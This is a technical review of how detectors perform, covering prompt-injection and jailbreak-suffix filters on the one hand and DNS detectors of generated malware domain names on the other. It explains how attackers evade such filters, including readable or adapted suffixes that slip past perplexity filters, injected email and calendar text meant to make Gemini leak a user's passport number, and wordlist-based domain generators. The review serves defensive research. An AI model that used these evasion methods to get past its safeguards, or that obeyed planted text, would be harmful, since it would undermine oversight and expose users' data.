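Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, did the base-rate calculation for detectors of prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a model's input to override what its user or operator wants. Their best classifier had an F1 score above 0.98. With nine normal prompts for every attack, 89% of its alarms would be right, but with 999 normal prompts for every attack, only 7% would be. For a second classifier, the share would drop from 81% to 4%. These results imply that the two classifiers wrongly flag only about 1.3% and 2.5% of normal prompts.

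Test sets usually contain a much larger share of attacks than real traffic does, which hides the effect of false alarms. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), 88.2% of the test prompts were attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have been right 88.2% of the time. Half of Alshaalan and Rodrigues's main test set consisted of attacks. They chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on that set, which works out to a false alarm for roughly one normal prompt in five. They had picked normal prompts that were hard to tell from attacks, so ordinary traffic should cause fewer false alarms, but a service would still need a much stricter threshold.

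### Hostnames that look random

Filters for domain names have the same problem, because much harmless software also produces strange names. Wong (2023), in *Detecting Domain-Generation Algorithm (DGA) Based Fully-Qualified Domain Names (FQDNs) with Shannon Entropy*, scored the full hostnames in a DNS log and added one produced by SUNBURST, the malware in the SolarWinds attack of 2020. Wong's script flags any hostname scoring more than two standard deviations above the average, which put the threshold at 2.23.

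SUNBURST's hostname scored 3.28, so the script caught it. But a Home Depot hostname scored 3.59, and three from the tracking service online-metrix.net scored between 3.66 and 3.70, so any threshold low enough to catch SUNBURST also flags those four. The script also flagged hostnames of the survey company Qualtrics and storecatalogrevocation.storequality.microsoft.com, which is made of English words.

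That last one seems odd for a randomness score, but Wong's score uses character probabilities from a table of popular domains, not single-string entropy. It also grows with length, so the script mostly finds long hostnames. In the printed examples, the score is about 0.05 per character for names as different as xp.apple.com and ykpxeewrtzypdrg.lan. The second name looks random but scores only 0.96, below the average of 1.26.

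Measuring the entropy of each string separately would not solve the problem, because legitimate hostnames can also score high. Wong also quotes 4z9p5tjmcbnblehp4557z1d136.avqs.mcafee.com, a hostname that McAfee's antivirus software uses to send data to the company, much as SUNBURST encoded information about its victims in hostnames. The first part of the McAfee name has an entropy of 4.13 bits, well above the 3.5 that DomainTools suggests as a sign of a generated name.

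*Crossing the Threshold* (Krishnan, Taylor and colleagues, 2013) found that harmless programs were increasingly using generated names. Content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites' files close to users, generated names for short-lived objects. The Chrome browser looked up three random ten-letter names each time it started, to check whether the DNS server returned a proper error for names that don't exist. Services that list spam senders also received queries in the form of generated names.

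In a test on a day of traffic from a university campus, the divergence method of Yadav and colleagues caught all the malicious groups of domain names but had a false alarm rate of 28%. Among groups belonging to content delivery networks, it flagged 28% of Amazon's, 64% of Cloudfront's and 82% of those from one Google service. Only 17 of the roughly 42,900 groups in the data were malicious, so the method would have raised about 12,000 false alarms, and only 0.14% of its alarms would have been correct. Exempting the popular delivery networks lowered the false alarm rate to 12.5%, still leaving thousands of false alarms a day.

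Limiting the filter to failed lookups removes most normal traffic, but not all of the harmless names that look random. *Analyzing the Real-World Applicability of DGA Classifiers* (2020) collected failed lookups from a German university and Siemens. Most of the harmless ones came from typing errors, but some were names generated by Chrome and antivirus software.

Classifiers trained on generated names do better, though it is hard to say by how much. *Inline Detection of DGA Domains Using Side Information* (2020) ran several on one day of real traffic and looked up the flagged names in DGArchive, a database of names computed from known DGAs. The database contained about 61% of the names one classifier flagged and 34% of those flagged by another. Some of the remaining names may come from unknown malware, and a match doesn't prove that the classifier was right, because DGArchive also contains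 many names of popular websites.

### Keys, code and unusual prompts

People paste access keys, order numbers and file hashes into prompts, and no language model can predict a random string. Suppose each character in a key is equally likely to be any of 64, and the tokenizer puts two characters in each token. Each token then has 64², or 4,096, equally likely values, so even the best possible model would have a perplexity of about 4,096 on the key. For a random identifier written in hexadecimal, which uses only 16 characters, the perplexity would be about 16², or 256. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 and 10-token windows would pass the identifier but flag the key if it was long enough to fill a window.

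Typing errors are less of a problem, because they are usually spread out. A misspelt word may break into three unlikely tokens. If those average 9 nats and the other seven tokens in the window average 3, the whole window averages 4.8 nats, a perplexity of about 120. Reaching 1,000 would take several misspelt words in a row.

Ordinary source code contains few strings that look as random as a secret key. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) tests a scanner that looks for passwords and keys left in code by mistake. One of the scanner's rules flags strings with high entropy. On 292,527 lines from four projects, that rule raised one false alarm. It flagged a list of the characters allowed in web addresses, which has high entropy because no character repeats.

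A language model's perplexity is a different measure, and code does cause trouble for it. The Gemini study warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so one threshold and window length may not suit every topic. The study set its threshold on emails, so its low false alarm rates don't apply to code, web addresses or mathematics. Boreiko and colleagues found with German and Finnish queries that language matters too.

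Trained detectors show most clearly how much false alarm rates can vary between kinds of text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured their false alarms on data that AI agents receive from other programs, such as a customer's order record. ProtectAI v2, a widely available detector of prompt injection, flagged 0.5% of normal web pages and 1.2% of normal emails, but it flagged 30.1% of one set of program output and 66.9% of another. None of the flagged output contained instructions.

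False alarms also add up over a task, because an agent may read several outputs and a single alarm can stop the task. On the first set, flagging 30.1% of outputs would have stopped 69.1% of tasks. Other detectors in the same comparison flagged almost nothing, so high false alarm rates on program output are avoidable. But a detector's false alarm rate on ordinary text did not predict its rate on program output, so a defender has to measure both.

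Moving the threshold can't always fix this. Shire and Kim tested their classifiers on harmless prompts about security topics from public collections. No threshold kept the F1 score at 0.95 or more while flagging 10% or fewer of these prompts. The best classifier still flagged 22.6% on average. It gave about a third of all the harmless prompts in their hardest test set a score above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of its mistakes were not borderline.

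Adding training data reduced false alarms only on test prompts that resembled the new data. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts with security vocabulary, which cut the false alarm rate on similar prompts from 48% to 0.1%, but the rate on prompts from public collections stayed at 31%. A perplexity filter's threshold depends just as much on the normal text the defender used to set it, although the filter doesn't learn security vocabulary in this way.

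### NVIDIA's two thresholds

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's library for adding safety checks to language-model applications, offers two perplexity rules. Both use GPT-2 Large to compute perplexity. *Jailbreak Protection*, a page of the current documentation, gives their default thresholds and measured error rates.

| Rule | Default threshold | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length divided by perplexity | 89.79 | 31.19% of jailbreaks | 7.44% |
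| Perplexity of the start or end of the prompt | 1,845.65 | 49 of 50 prompts from Zou and colleagues' type of search | 0.04% |

The first rule flags long prompts with low perplexity. A suffix filter does the opposite and looks for high perplexity, so adding an improbable suffix usually lowers a prompt's score under this rule. The rule suits handwritten jailbreaks, which tend to be long and fluent, but many normal prompts are too. If length is measured in characters, which the documentation doesn't specify, the rule flags any text with a perplexity of 20 that is longer than about 1,800 characters, or roughly 300 words. NVIDIA found many false alarms on prompts that resembled an operator's instructions to a model, but considers the rule generally safe for simple question answering.

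The second rule, the suffix filter, examines only prompts of more than 20 words, which avoids very short texts, whose perplexity is unreliable. NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among its 50 attack prompts, so the filter was bound to catch 49 of them, and that result is little evidence of how well it would catch new suffixes. The false alarm rate of 0.04% is more informative. At that rate, the million prompts would produce 400 false alarms, and between 2% and 3% of all alarms would be real attacks. NVIDIA measured the rate mostly on English text and warns that both rules raise significantly more false alarms on other languages and on code, but it gives no figures.

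In a separate container, which NVIDIA recommends for production, the rules take an average of 115 milliseconds to run on a graphics processor and about two seconds on an ordinary processor. If the detector fails or takes too long, the library lets the prompt through and logs the failure. This keeps the service running, but an operator who doesn't watch the log may not notice that the filter has stopped working.

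### Alerts that can wait and prompts that can't

A DNS filter can wait for several strange names before deciding, because an infected machine usually looks up many. Krishnan and colleagues used this to build a test that ignores spelling. It checks whether each failed lookup is for a domain that has already failed for the same machine, since a clean machine tends to repeat the same few failures while an infected one keeps failing on new domains.

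The test keeps a running ratio of how likely the failed lookups would be on an infected machine to how likely they would be on a clean one. Suppose 20% of a clean machine's failed lookups are for new domains, compared with 90% of an infected machine's. Each new domain then multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and each repeat multiplies it by 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. With Krishnan and colleagues' settings, the test declares a machine infected when the ratio reaches 99 and clean when it falls to 1/99. Four new domains in a row trigger an alarm, since 4.5⁴ is 410. Three repeats in a row clear the machine, and the test starts again.

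On the campus network, the test detected 94% of infected machines with a false alarm rate of 0.2%. It needed three to four new domains on average, and never more than nine. In a sample of 60 infected machines, it detected 50 before or just as they reached their controller. Because the test has to wait for enough domains, some machines reach their controller before it detects them, and malware that looks up names very slowly can stay undetected for hours.

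An analyst can also examine alerts in groups. Krishnan and colleagues took the 747 machines flagged on one day and grouped them by the failed domain lookups they had in common. Four of the 23 groups contained 59 of the 88 machines known to be infected. At most 12% of the alarms were correct, but an analyst checking the groups would have found most of the known infections quickly.

Another advantage of domain names is that the same harmless ones are looked up repeatedly. *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (2017) describes a detector for stolen data hidden in DNS lookups. After two days of use, it raised at most one false alarm a day about a domain it had not flagged before. The researchers suggest collecting the harmless domains in an allow-list before switching on automatic blocking. Prompts rarely repeat word for word, so an allow-list would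 do little to reduce a prompt filter's false alarms.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for how long to wait before responding to alarms, since acting on every alarm wastes effort when attackers are rare and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. A prompt filter can't wait long, because the user expects an answer within seconds, and it has only one prompt to judge. The running total of Alshaalan and Rodrigues accumulates evidence much as the DNS test does, but it has to stop at the end of the prompt. Later prompts from the same user may help to identify an attacker, but by then the model has already answered the first one.

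If the filter blocks a normal prompt, the user gets no answer. Shire and Kim call such a block "terminal", unlike a model's mistaken refusal, which a user can sometimes get around by rephrasing the request. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) lists interrupted work, loss of trust in the filter and extra operating costs among the consequences of false alarms. Some users are affected more than others. A service with an average false alarm rate of 0.1% may still block a programmer several times a day if their prompts contain keys.

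Whether to block depends on how the harm from false alarms compares with the harm from successful attacks. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the filter in the earlier example blocks about 100 normal prompts for each suffix it stops, so blocking makes sense only if letting one suffix through does more than 100 times as much harm as refusing one normal user. At 5%, it would have to do more than 5,000 times as much harm. Some suffixes fail to change the model's answer, so the average suffix does less harm than a successful one.

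*From Detection to Decision* tested whether current prompt-injection detectors could block attacks on their own, and concluded that none was suitable for automatic blocking on the mix of prompts tested. With thresholds that allowed 1% false alarms, the detectors caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks. A filter can still be useful if the service checks flagged prompts more closely instead of rejecting them, as Jain and colleagues suggested. A false alarm then adds some computing time and a short delay, but the user still gets an answer.

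## Domain names built from wordlists

Domain name filters detect strange spelling, but a DGA doesn't have to produce it. A DGA needs a long list of names that are mostly unregistered, and it can make one by pairing ordinary words.

### How much choice two words give

A list of 400 words yields 400 × 400 = 160,000 ordered pairs. Conficker's first version used 250 names a day, and at that rate the pairs would last 640 days without a repeat. If the generator picks both words uniformly at random, every pair is equally likely and the choice carries log₂ 160,000 = 17.3 bits of entropy. In a ten-letter name, that is 1.7 bits per letter. A generator that draws each letter uniformly has 4.7 bits per letter, so four random letters give more possible names than two words from the list.

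This quantity is the generator's entropy per character, and by this measure wordlist output is low in entropy. But calculating it requires the wordlist, which a filter applied to a single name doesn't have. The 17.3 bits measure the uncertainty of someone who knows the list but not the seed.

When an attacker builds a domain name from words, somebody may already own it. *Real-Time Detection of Dictionary DGA Network Traffic using Deep Learning* (Highnam, Puzio and colleagues, 2020) mentions avoiding such collisions as an advantage of random letters. A collision does little harm to the malware, which tries the next name. It can cause more trouble for a defender who computes the list in advance and blocks it, since the list may include real websites. Bambenek Consulting, which publishes feeds of generated names, rates this risk as high for the suppobox family.

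Most malware still generates domain names from random characters. Lee and colleagues note that word-based DGAs are relatively uncommon in real traffic. Perhaps attackers have little reason to switch to wordlists because many networks don't judge names by their spelling.

### Suppobox, matsnu and gozi

Three families appear in most tests of wordlist detection. One of them, Suppobox, joins two words from a list of 384, which gives 147,456 pairs, according to Patsakis and Casino. *Dictionary Extraction and Detection of Algorithmically Generated Domain Names in Passive DNS Traffic* (Pereira, Coleman and colleagues, 2018) gives heavenshake.net, heavenshare.net and leadershare.net as examples. Bambenek Consulting describes a list of 85 names, with a new one every 8.5 minutes.

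Matsnu alternates verbs from a list of 878 with nouns from a list of 1,008 until the name has about 24 characters. Gozi takes its words from public documents whose web addresses are unlikely to change, such as the text of a software licence. It keeps words of at least three letters and joins them into names of 12 to 23 characters. *The Potential of LLMs for Generating Malicious Domain Names* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) lists four Gozi wordlists with between 558 and 4,379 words. One, labelled "LUTHER", is probably the source of Latin names such as nisisacerdotipapefalse.com.

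The table compares the generator's entropy per letter with single-string entropy. The gozi name comes from *The machines are watching* (Pelayo-Benedet, Rodríguez and Gañán, 2025). The calculation assumes that the name's two words come from the longest of the four lists.

| Name | Family | Total choice (bits) | Generator's entropy per letter (bits) | Single-string entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
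| dutykind | suppobox | 17.2 | 2.1 | 2.75 |
| limitingcopyright | gozi | 24.2 | 1.4 | 3.38 |
| songneckspiritprintmetal | matsnu | 49 | 2.1 | 3.66 |
| qsqzphbn | Conficker | 37.6 | 4.7 | 2.75 |

The Conficker name has by far the highest generator entropy per letter, but its single-string entropy ties for the lowest. The Matsnu name has more total generator entropy than the eight-letter Conficker name because it uses five words.

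A reference model of normal names doesn't separate these families from legitimate sites either. Patsakis and Casino cite a finding that more than two thirds of the most popular domain names contain an English word and about a third consist entirely of English words. *Not all DGAs are Born the Same* (2023) scores a name by how often its letter sequences occur in well-known names. The scores of gozi, suppobox, matsnu and a fourth wordlist family, nymaim, overlapped strongly with those of popular sites. In *Automatic Detection of Malware-Generated Domains with Recurrent Neural Models* (2017), a bigram model caught only 12.5% of suppobox names.

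### Scam text messages, 2022 to 2025

Wong and Hastings followed an attacker who switched from random letters to words. They collected domain names from links in scam text messages sent between 2022 and 2025, probably by a single group, and called the collection Gravity Falls. The names fall into four groups, roughly one for each year:

- In 2022 the names were random strings of five to eight letters.
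- In 2023 they were pairs of dictionary words.
- In 2024 they imitated parcel services, often with a word like "track" followed by random characters.
- In 2025 they referred to road tolls, fines and government offices, again with random endings.

Wong and Hastings drew 3,000 names from each group and ran four detectors on them. All the names in these groups are hostile, so the reported accuracy equals the detection rate.

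| Detector | Random letters | Joined words | Parcel names | Toll and government names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 5.0% | 0.7% | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| Exp0se, rule-based | 91.7% | 1.5% | 39.8% | 46.7% |
| LSTM network | 0.2% | 0.4% | 6.4% | 10.8% |
| DGAD, convolutional network | 91.2% | 4.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Exp0se applies fixed limits to a name's entropy, number of consonants and length. It caught 2,752 of the 3,000 random names but only 44 of the names made by joining words. DGAD, a neural network trained on other generated names, caught 2,735 of the random names and 133 of the joined-word names. Both tools worked well until the group switched its generator to words, so the switch probably caused the drop.

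The other two results are weaker evidence about the effect of using words, because these detectors also failed on the random strings. The entropy score uses letter frequencies from popular domains. In the formula as Wong and Hastings print it, each character c adds −p(c) log₂ p(c). With English letter frequencies, an e would add 0.38 bits and a q only 0.01, so a name with rare letters scores lower than an ordinary name of the same length. The score also grows with length, as in Wong's hostname test. Both effects make random strings of five to eight letters harder to detect.

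The LSTM's 0.2% on random letters is harder to explain. Wong and Hastings got the same results when they ran the tool again, so they saw no sign that it was malfunctioning. They conclude that it generalises poorly to these names.

Exp0se did much better than DGAD on the parcel and toll names, perhaps because the random endings pushed many of them past one of Exp0se's fixed limits. It still missed more than half of the names.

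Wong and Hastings also sampled 3,000 names from each of four lists of popular sites but report no false alarm rates for them, so the 91% figures could come with many false alarms. The tools are older, publicly available ones, and newer detectors might do better. The malicious names come from one criminal group, and the researchers had to reconstruct much of the early data in 2026 from historical DNS records.

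The scammers usually sent a message within 24 hours of registering the domain name it contained. The registration's age would therefore be a useful clue even when the name's spelling is not, which fits the gains Curtin and colleagues got from registration records.

### Repeated words give away a short list

A suppobox name can look normal by itself, but a batch of them soon repeats words because the wordlist is so short. If each name combines two words drawn with equal probability from a list of 384, the chance that some word has repeated passes 50% after 12 names, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday.

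Patsakis and Casino turned this into a detector that needs no training. It collects each machine's failed lookups, splits the names into words and counts every word longer than three letters. It raises an alarm when any word has occurred three times. They set the threshold at three because two similar failed lookups could come from a typing error.

If names are drawn evenly from a list of 384 words, the chance that some word has appeared three times reaches 50% after about 45 names. In the tests, almost every family triggered the alarm in fewer than 30 failed lookups, probably because the generators don't use all words equally often. A machine trying suppobox's 85 names would therefore trigger it about a third of the way through, unless it reached its controller first.

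Longer wordlists delay detection. The family nymaim2 takes its first word from a list of 2,450 and its second from a list of 4,387. By the same calculation, a third occurrence becomes more likely than not after about 270 names. Patsakis and Casino also needed many more lookups for this family than for the others.

They therefore added a structural test that checks a machine's five most recent failed lookups for shared features, such as whether all the names are longer than ten characters or contain the same number of words. On most wordlist families, including nymaim2, the test triggered after just over five lookups on average, compared with 24 for names of popular websites.

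But popular websites are a poor stand-in for failed lookups. Patsakis and Casino also tried the structure test on 3,547 failed lookups from their own university, where it triggered after 6.9 lookups on average. Only about 7% of those names came from known malware, so most of the alarms must have involved harmless names, and the test would probably flag many clean machines. Patsakis and Casino report no false alarm rate for the word count, which could also misfire. If a company retires servers whose addresses all contain its name, other machines may keep looking them up and repeat the same word.

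WordGraph, a method from Pereira and colleagues, recovers the wordlist from a large batch of failed lookups. It compares every pair of names and extracts the longest string of letters they have in common, such as "share" in heavenshare and leadershare. It then links two of these strings if they occur together in a name. Words from a DGA's list form dense clusters because the generator keeps recombining them, while normal names show no such pattern. A classifier trained on these patterns still works after the malware changes its list. However, Highnam and colleagues say the method takes too much computation for many systems, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of names.

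All these methods need failed lookups. Lee and colleagues point out that some malware produces none until defenders take down its main server, because its DGA stays dormant until then. Attackers can also avoid failed lookups by registering every name in advance. Infoblox's *RDGAs the next chapter in domain generation algorithms* reports that the Hancitor malware used such names for years without most of the security industry noticing. The Gravity Falls names were registered too, so a phone that opened one of the links would not have produced a failed lookup.

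### Networks that learn the list

A classifier judging a single name can still exploit a short wordlist if it learns the list from examples. A model built on suppobox's 384 words gives dutykind a probability of 1 in 147,456, or 17.2 bits of surprise. Under English letter frequencies, the name's eight letters have a total surprise of 38.2 bits. The much lower surprise under the first model is evidence that suppobox produced the name. A good model of normal names would also include common words, so the real gap is smaller, but the comparison works the same way.

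In the 2017 study where a bigram model caught 12.5% of suppobox names, a neural network caught 93.1% of them but only 15.8% of matsnu names. The study suggests that 12,714 examples were too few for the network to learn matsnu's list of more than 1,300 verbs and nouns. Another reason for such failures, according to Highnam and colleagues, is that detectors trained on every kind of DGA are trained mostly on random-letter families and adapt to those.

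They therefore trained their own network, Bilbo, with malware names from wordlist families only. The training data contained about 177,000 names from gozi, matsnu and suppobox and the same number of popular domain names. Bilbo runs an LSTM and a convolutional network in parallel on each name, then combines the features they extract. The convolutional part processes stretches of two to six characters, about the length of a syllable or short word.

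Bilbo reached an F1 score of 96.6% with a false alarm rate of 4.5%. This seems to contradict Curtin and colleagues, who concluded that nobody can build an effective classifier for such families from single names. But the test names came from the same wordlists as the training names. Highnam and colleagues also trained Bilbo on two families and tested it on the third:

| Family left out of training | Accuracy | F1 score | AUROC |
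|---|---|---|---|
| gozi | 67% | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| suppobox | 67% | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| matsnu | 62% | 0.42 | 0.83 |

If half of the test names were normal, as in the main test, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the accuracy and F1 scores imply that Bilbo caught only about 38% of gozi's names, 43% of suppobox's and 28% of matsnu's. So most of its success in the main test depended on training with names from the same wordlists, and Curtin and colleagues were largely right about families that a classifier was not trained on.

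The AUROC values are better than the accuracy suggests because Bilbo still gave most names from the missing family a higher score than most normal names. A threshold below the 0.5 used in the test would have caught more of them but raised more false alarms. Length may explain some of this ranking, since the popular domain names averaged nine characters and those from gozi and matsnu were much longer. The families also share some words and syllables, especially gozi and matsnu.

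A learned wordlist stays useful for as long as the malware's author keeps using it. Highnam and colleagues trained Bilbo on names from 2016 and 2017, then tested it again on names from a single day in November 2019. It caught 99.6% of the names from suppobox, 94.7% from gozi and 90.2% from matsnu.

The researchers also ran Bilbo on four hours of traffic at a large financial company, with about 65,000 unique names in two samples. At a false alarm rate of 4.5%, this would produce roughly 2,900 false alarms, too many for analysts to investigate individually. The researchers looked at the highest-scoring names and found five suspicious networks, one of which included boilingbeetle. All five carried advertising, apparently using generated names to get around ad blockers. Bilbo had correctly recognised names made from wordlists, but none of the networks was a botnet, so they were false alarms for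 a defender looking for malware. Better recognition of wordlists would not remove them.

### Knowledge of words beyond the list

A classifier might generalise better if it used the meanings of words. Koh and Rhodes (2018), in *Inline Detection of Domain Generation Algorithms with Context-Sensitive Word Embeddings*, split each name into words and represent them with numbers that a language model learned from a large body of unrelated text. A small classifier then learns which combinations are typical of a DGA. Koh and Rhodes argue that it learns what kinds of words each family uses rather than memorising the wordlists, some of which contain several hundred words. This could help with words missing from the training examples. It still gives no reason to suspect a name like darkhope, whose two words go together naturally.

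General language models cover far more words, but that alone doesn't make them good detectors. Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues used nine commercial models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to classify domain names without training them for the task. The models wrongly flagged between 13% and 32% of normal names. They identified the malware family almost perfectly for names made of hexadecimal digits but did poorly on names made of words. Current models may do better, although they still have only two or three ordinary words to go on.

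Other researchers have built generators to test detectors. CharBot evades many existing classifiers, although Patsakis and Casino's random forest caught 98% of its names after training on examples. MaskDGA roughly halved the average F1 score of four published classifiers.

Ye and colleagues tested three detectors on names written by a language model, which has a much larger vocabulary than any known DGA. The detectors had caught between 90% and 99% of names from existing wordlist families, but they caught 37%, 9% and 10% of the new ones. After the researchers added 200 examples to the training data, the rates rose to 91%, 94% and 87%.

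False alarms increased considerably after the change, although Ye and colleagues describe the effect on other names as a slight drop. The share of normal names mistaken for generated ones rose from 7% to 17% and from 5% to 15% for the two more accurate detectors, and from 32% to 47% for the third. Part of the improvement in detection therefore came from flagging more names of every kind.

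## Readable suffixes and the perplexity filter

A perplexity filter relies on optimised suffixes being improbable text, much as a domain filter relies on generated names having strange spelling. An attacker can evade the perplexity filter by lowering the average perplexity of the whole prompt or by making the suffix itself readable, and these attacks call for different defences.

### The Purple Problem

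In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) counted an answer as unsafe if it contained the word "purple", so that they could test defences without judging which answers are harmful. They trained three open models with 7 billion parameters each to avoid the word, then asked them 285 questions that invite it. All three models avoided it every time, but they almost always produced it when an optimised suffix was added after the question.

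They then added a perplexity filter like Alon and Kamfonas's. The table shows how often the filter and the model together kept the word from appearing.

| Model | Ordinary suffixes | Attacks adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 100% | 0% |
| Vicuna | 100% | 6.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 100% | 24.2% |

Before the attacker adapted, perplexity perfectly separated the attacks from natural questions. Afterwards, almost every attack prompt had a lower perplexity than any of the natural questions. A threshold low enough to catch these attacks would have flagged all the natural questions too.

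Kim and colleagues conclude that no classifier using only perplexity and length could stop the adapted attack. This is true of whole-prompt perplexity, the score they tested. However, the adapted prompts only had a lower average perplexity, and their suffixes were still gibberish, so windowed perplexity should still catch many of them, as it did in the 2023 adaptive test by Jain and colleagues.

Paraphrasing, which Jain and colleagues suggested for flagged prompts, also failed once the attacker knew about it. The defense's success rate fell from nearly 100% to between 10% and 38%. Kim and colleagues argue that attackers can always exploit the gap between what an input filter measures and what makes an answer unsafe. Checking the answer for the word "purple" would work perfectly, but no equally simple check exists for real harm.

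### Attack text in Gemini's emails

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports separate results for readable and unreadable attack text. In these tests, the attacker plants text in an email or calendar entry to try to get Gemini to send them the user's passport number when it retrieves that text for the user. One automated search, Beam Search, produces strings of unrelated tokens, while two others, Actor Critic and TAP, produce ordinary sentences.

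The first table shows how much of the attack text in emails a perplexity filter detected at a threshold that flagged 1% of normal emails.

| Attack text | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable (Beam Search) | 75% | 68.75% |
| Readable (Actor Critic) | 0% | 0% |
| Readable (TAP) | 0% | 0% |

The samples were probably very small. A rate of 68.75% would fit 11 detections out of 16, and the same study's rates of 81% and 90.5% at other thresholds would fit 17 and 19 out of 21. One attack more or less would change such rates by five or six percentage points, which is too little to matter given the large contrast between the rows.

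The researchers also measured how often attacks on Gemini 2.0 succeeded with the filter again set to allow 1% false alarms. These tests used calendar entries.

| Attack text | No filter | Filter, attack not adapted | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable (Beam Search) | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| Readable (Actor Critic) | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| Readable (TAP) | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |

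The 97.8% in this table is the result for the most successful of the several attack texts each search produces, so it doesn't contradict the high detection rates for unreadable text. If a filter catches three texts out of four, the attacker can use the fourth on every victim. An average detection rate therefore overstates the filter's protection against reusable attack texts.

Two of the three adapted attacks did worse than the originals. The researchers suspect that the defence gives the search a poor signal without making the model safer. An attacker can still use the original texts, so the higher figure in each row better measures the risk.

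DeepMind later trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of such attacks. On emails, the success rate of unreadable text fell from 74.8% to 4.2%, while TAP's readable text still succeeded 53.6% of the time. On calendar entries, the success rate of unreadable text fell to zero, while TAP's was still 94.6%. Training stopped most of the attacks that a perplexity filter can detect, so adding the filter to such a model would probably help little.

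The strongest defence in the Gemini 2.0 tests compared the user's request with the action the model was about to take, and ignored the attacker's text. Even attacks adapted to it succeeded at most 3% of the time. If a user asks for a summary of a meeting, for example, the model has no reason to change the calendar entry. This defence can't be used in the same way against suffixes because the user is the attacker, so there is no trusted request to compare the action with.

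Injected text also has an easier task than a suffix. Gemini is supposed to edit calendars and send emails, so the attacker can ask for these actions in plain language, whereas a suffix has to make a model do something it has learned to refuse. The Gemini results show that perplexity does not detect readable attacks, but they don't show how hard it is to find a readable suffix that works.

### A rise that lasts

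Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested readable suffixes directly. Their detector uses the running total described earlier to check for a change partway through the prompt. Average perplexity can miss this change because it can be the same for a prompt that is moderately unpredictable throughout and one that joins a predictable request to a less predictable suffix.

The detector measures this with next-token entropy, the model's uncertainty about each token before reading it. The entropy is close to zero after "The capital of France is" and much higher after "For my birthday I would like a", whichever token follows.

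The baseline comes from the system prompt. An example with invented values shows the calculation:

1. The median entropy over the system prompt is 2.0 nats.
2. The median distance from that value is 0.8 nats. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives a typical spread of 1.19 nats. For normally distributed values, this factor turns the median distance into the standard deviation.
3. A token in the user's message has an entropy of 3.19 nats. This is 1.19 above the baseline, so its standardised value Z is 1.
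4. The detector adds this 1 to the running total.

Using medians keeps a few extreme tokens in the system prompt from distorting the baseline.

In the example plots for Llama 2 7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues use a threshold of 43.9. Starting from zero, the total would reach this threshold after 44 suffix tokens if Z averaged 1, or after 22 if it averaged 2. The total rose abruptly for gibberish suffixes and more slowly for readable ones, whose results also varied more from prompt to prompt.

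A long but harmless prompt could easily cause a false alarm, because random fluctuations make the total wander even if Z averages zero. If the fluctuations are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the total takes about h² tokens on average to reach a threshold of h, which is about 1,900 tokens for a threshold of 43.9.

The usual remedy is to subtract a small constant, called the slack, at every token, which pulls the total back towards zero. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used no slack in their main tests. A slack of 0.5 lowered the F1 score on all six models, and on both Vicuna models the detector then scored below the best windowed filter. A slack of −0.5, which adds half a point per token, improved the score on all six. This raises the totals of longer prompts more, whatever they contain, so the scores may have improved because the attack prompts were longer than the normal ones.

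### How large the improvement is

On Llama 2 7B, the running total had an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best windowed filter. With 1,012 attacks and 1,012 normal prompts, flagging everything gives 0.67, so the useful part of the scale runs only from 0.67 to 1.

Whole-prompt perplexity scored 0.67, no better than flagging every prompt, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose normal prompts that matched the readable attacks in perplexity. This is a fair way to test which other signals remain when perplexity is uninformative. But the score is weak evidence of how a whole-prompt filter would perform on ordinary traffic, where many normal prompts have lower perplexity.

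The running total beat windowed perplexity by 0.06 to 0.08 on both Llama 2 models and Qwen2.5 14B, but by only 0.03 on Vicuna 13B and Qwen2.5 7B, and the two methods tied on Vicuna 7B. On these last three models, the running total's scores typically varied by 0.08 to 0.11 between the five parts of the data used for testing, so a lead of 0.03 could be chance.

The running total has a clearer advantage when normal prompts have unusually high perplexity. Alshaalan and Rodrigues replaced the normal prompts with ones whose perplexities were about three times as high. Averaged over the six models, the best windowed filter's F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.74, while the running total's stayed at about 0.82.

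A separate test with fewer attack methods gave a more extreme result. With the threshold that maximised F1, 15-token windows flagged 99% of the high-perplexity normal prompts. The running total flagged 18% of those prompts and caught 84% of the attacks. When the normal prompts had the same perplexities as the attacks, the running total's false alarm rate was 29%, far too high for a filter that blocks prompts automatically.

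Alshaalan and Rodrigues also left out one attack method at a time, set the detector's threshold using the others, and tested it on the one left out. In this test the running total no longer did better than windowed perplexity, with an average F1 score of 0.47 against 0.48.

Two features of this test make the result less damaging than it looks:

- Each test contained only 100 to 312 attacks but still had 1,012 normal prompts, so false alarms weighed more heavily. With the same detection and false alarm rates as in the main test on Llama 2 7B, the average F1 score would be about 0.56. Most of the drop from 0.82 therefore comes from the changed mix of prompts.
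- For windowed perplexity, the comparison uses whichever window length worked best on each missing method. A defender facing a new attack would not know that length in advance.

Independent work supports looking at changes along the prompt. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) studied next-token entropy at different layers (successive stages of computation) of a language model. The average and variance of entropy over a whole jailbreak prompt carried little information, while measures of how entropy changes from token to token carried more.

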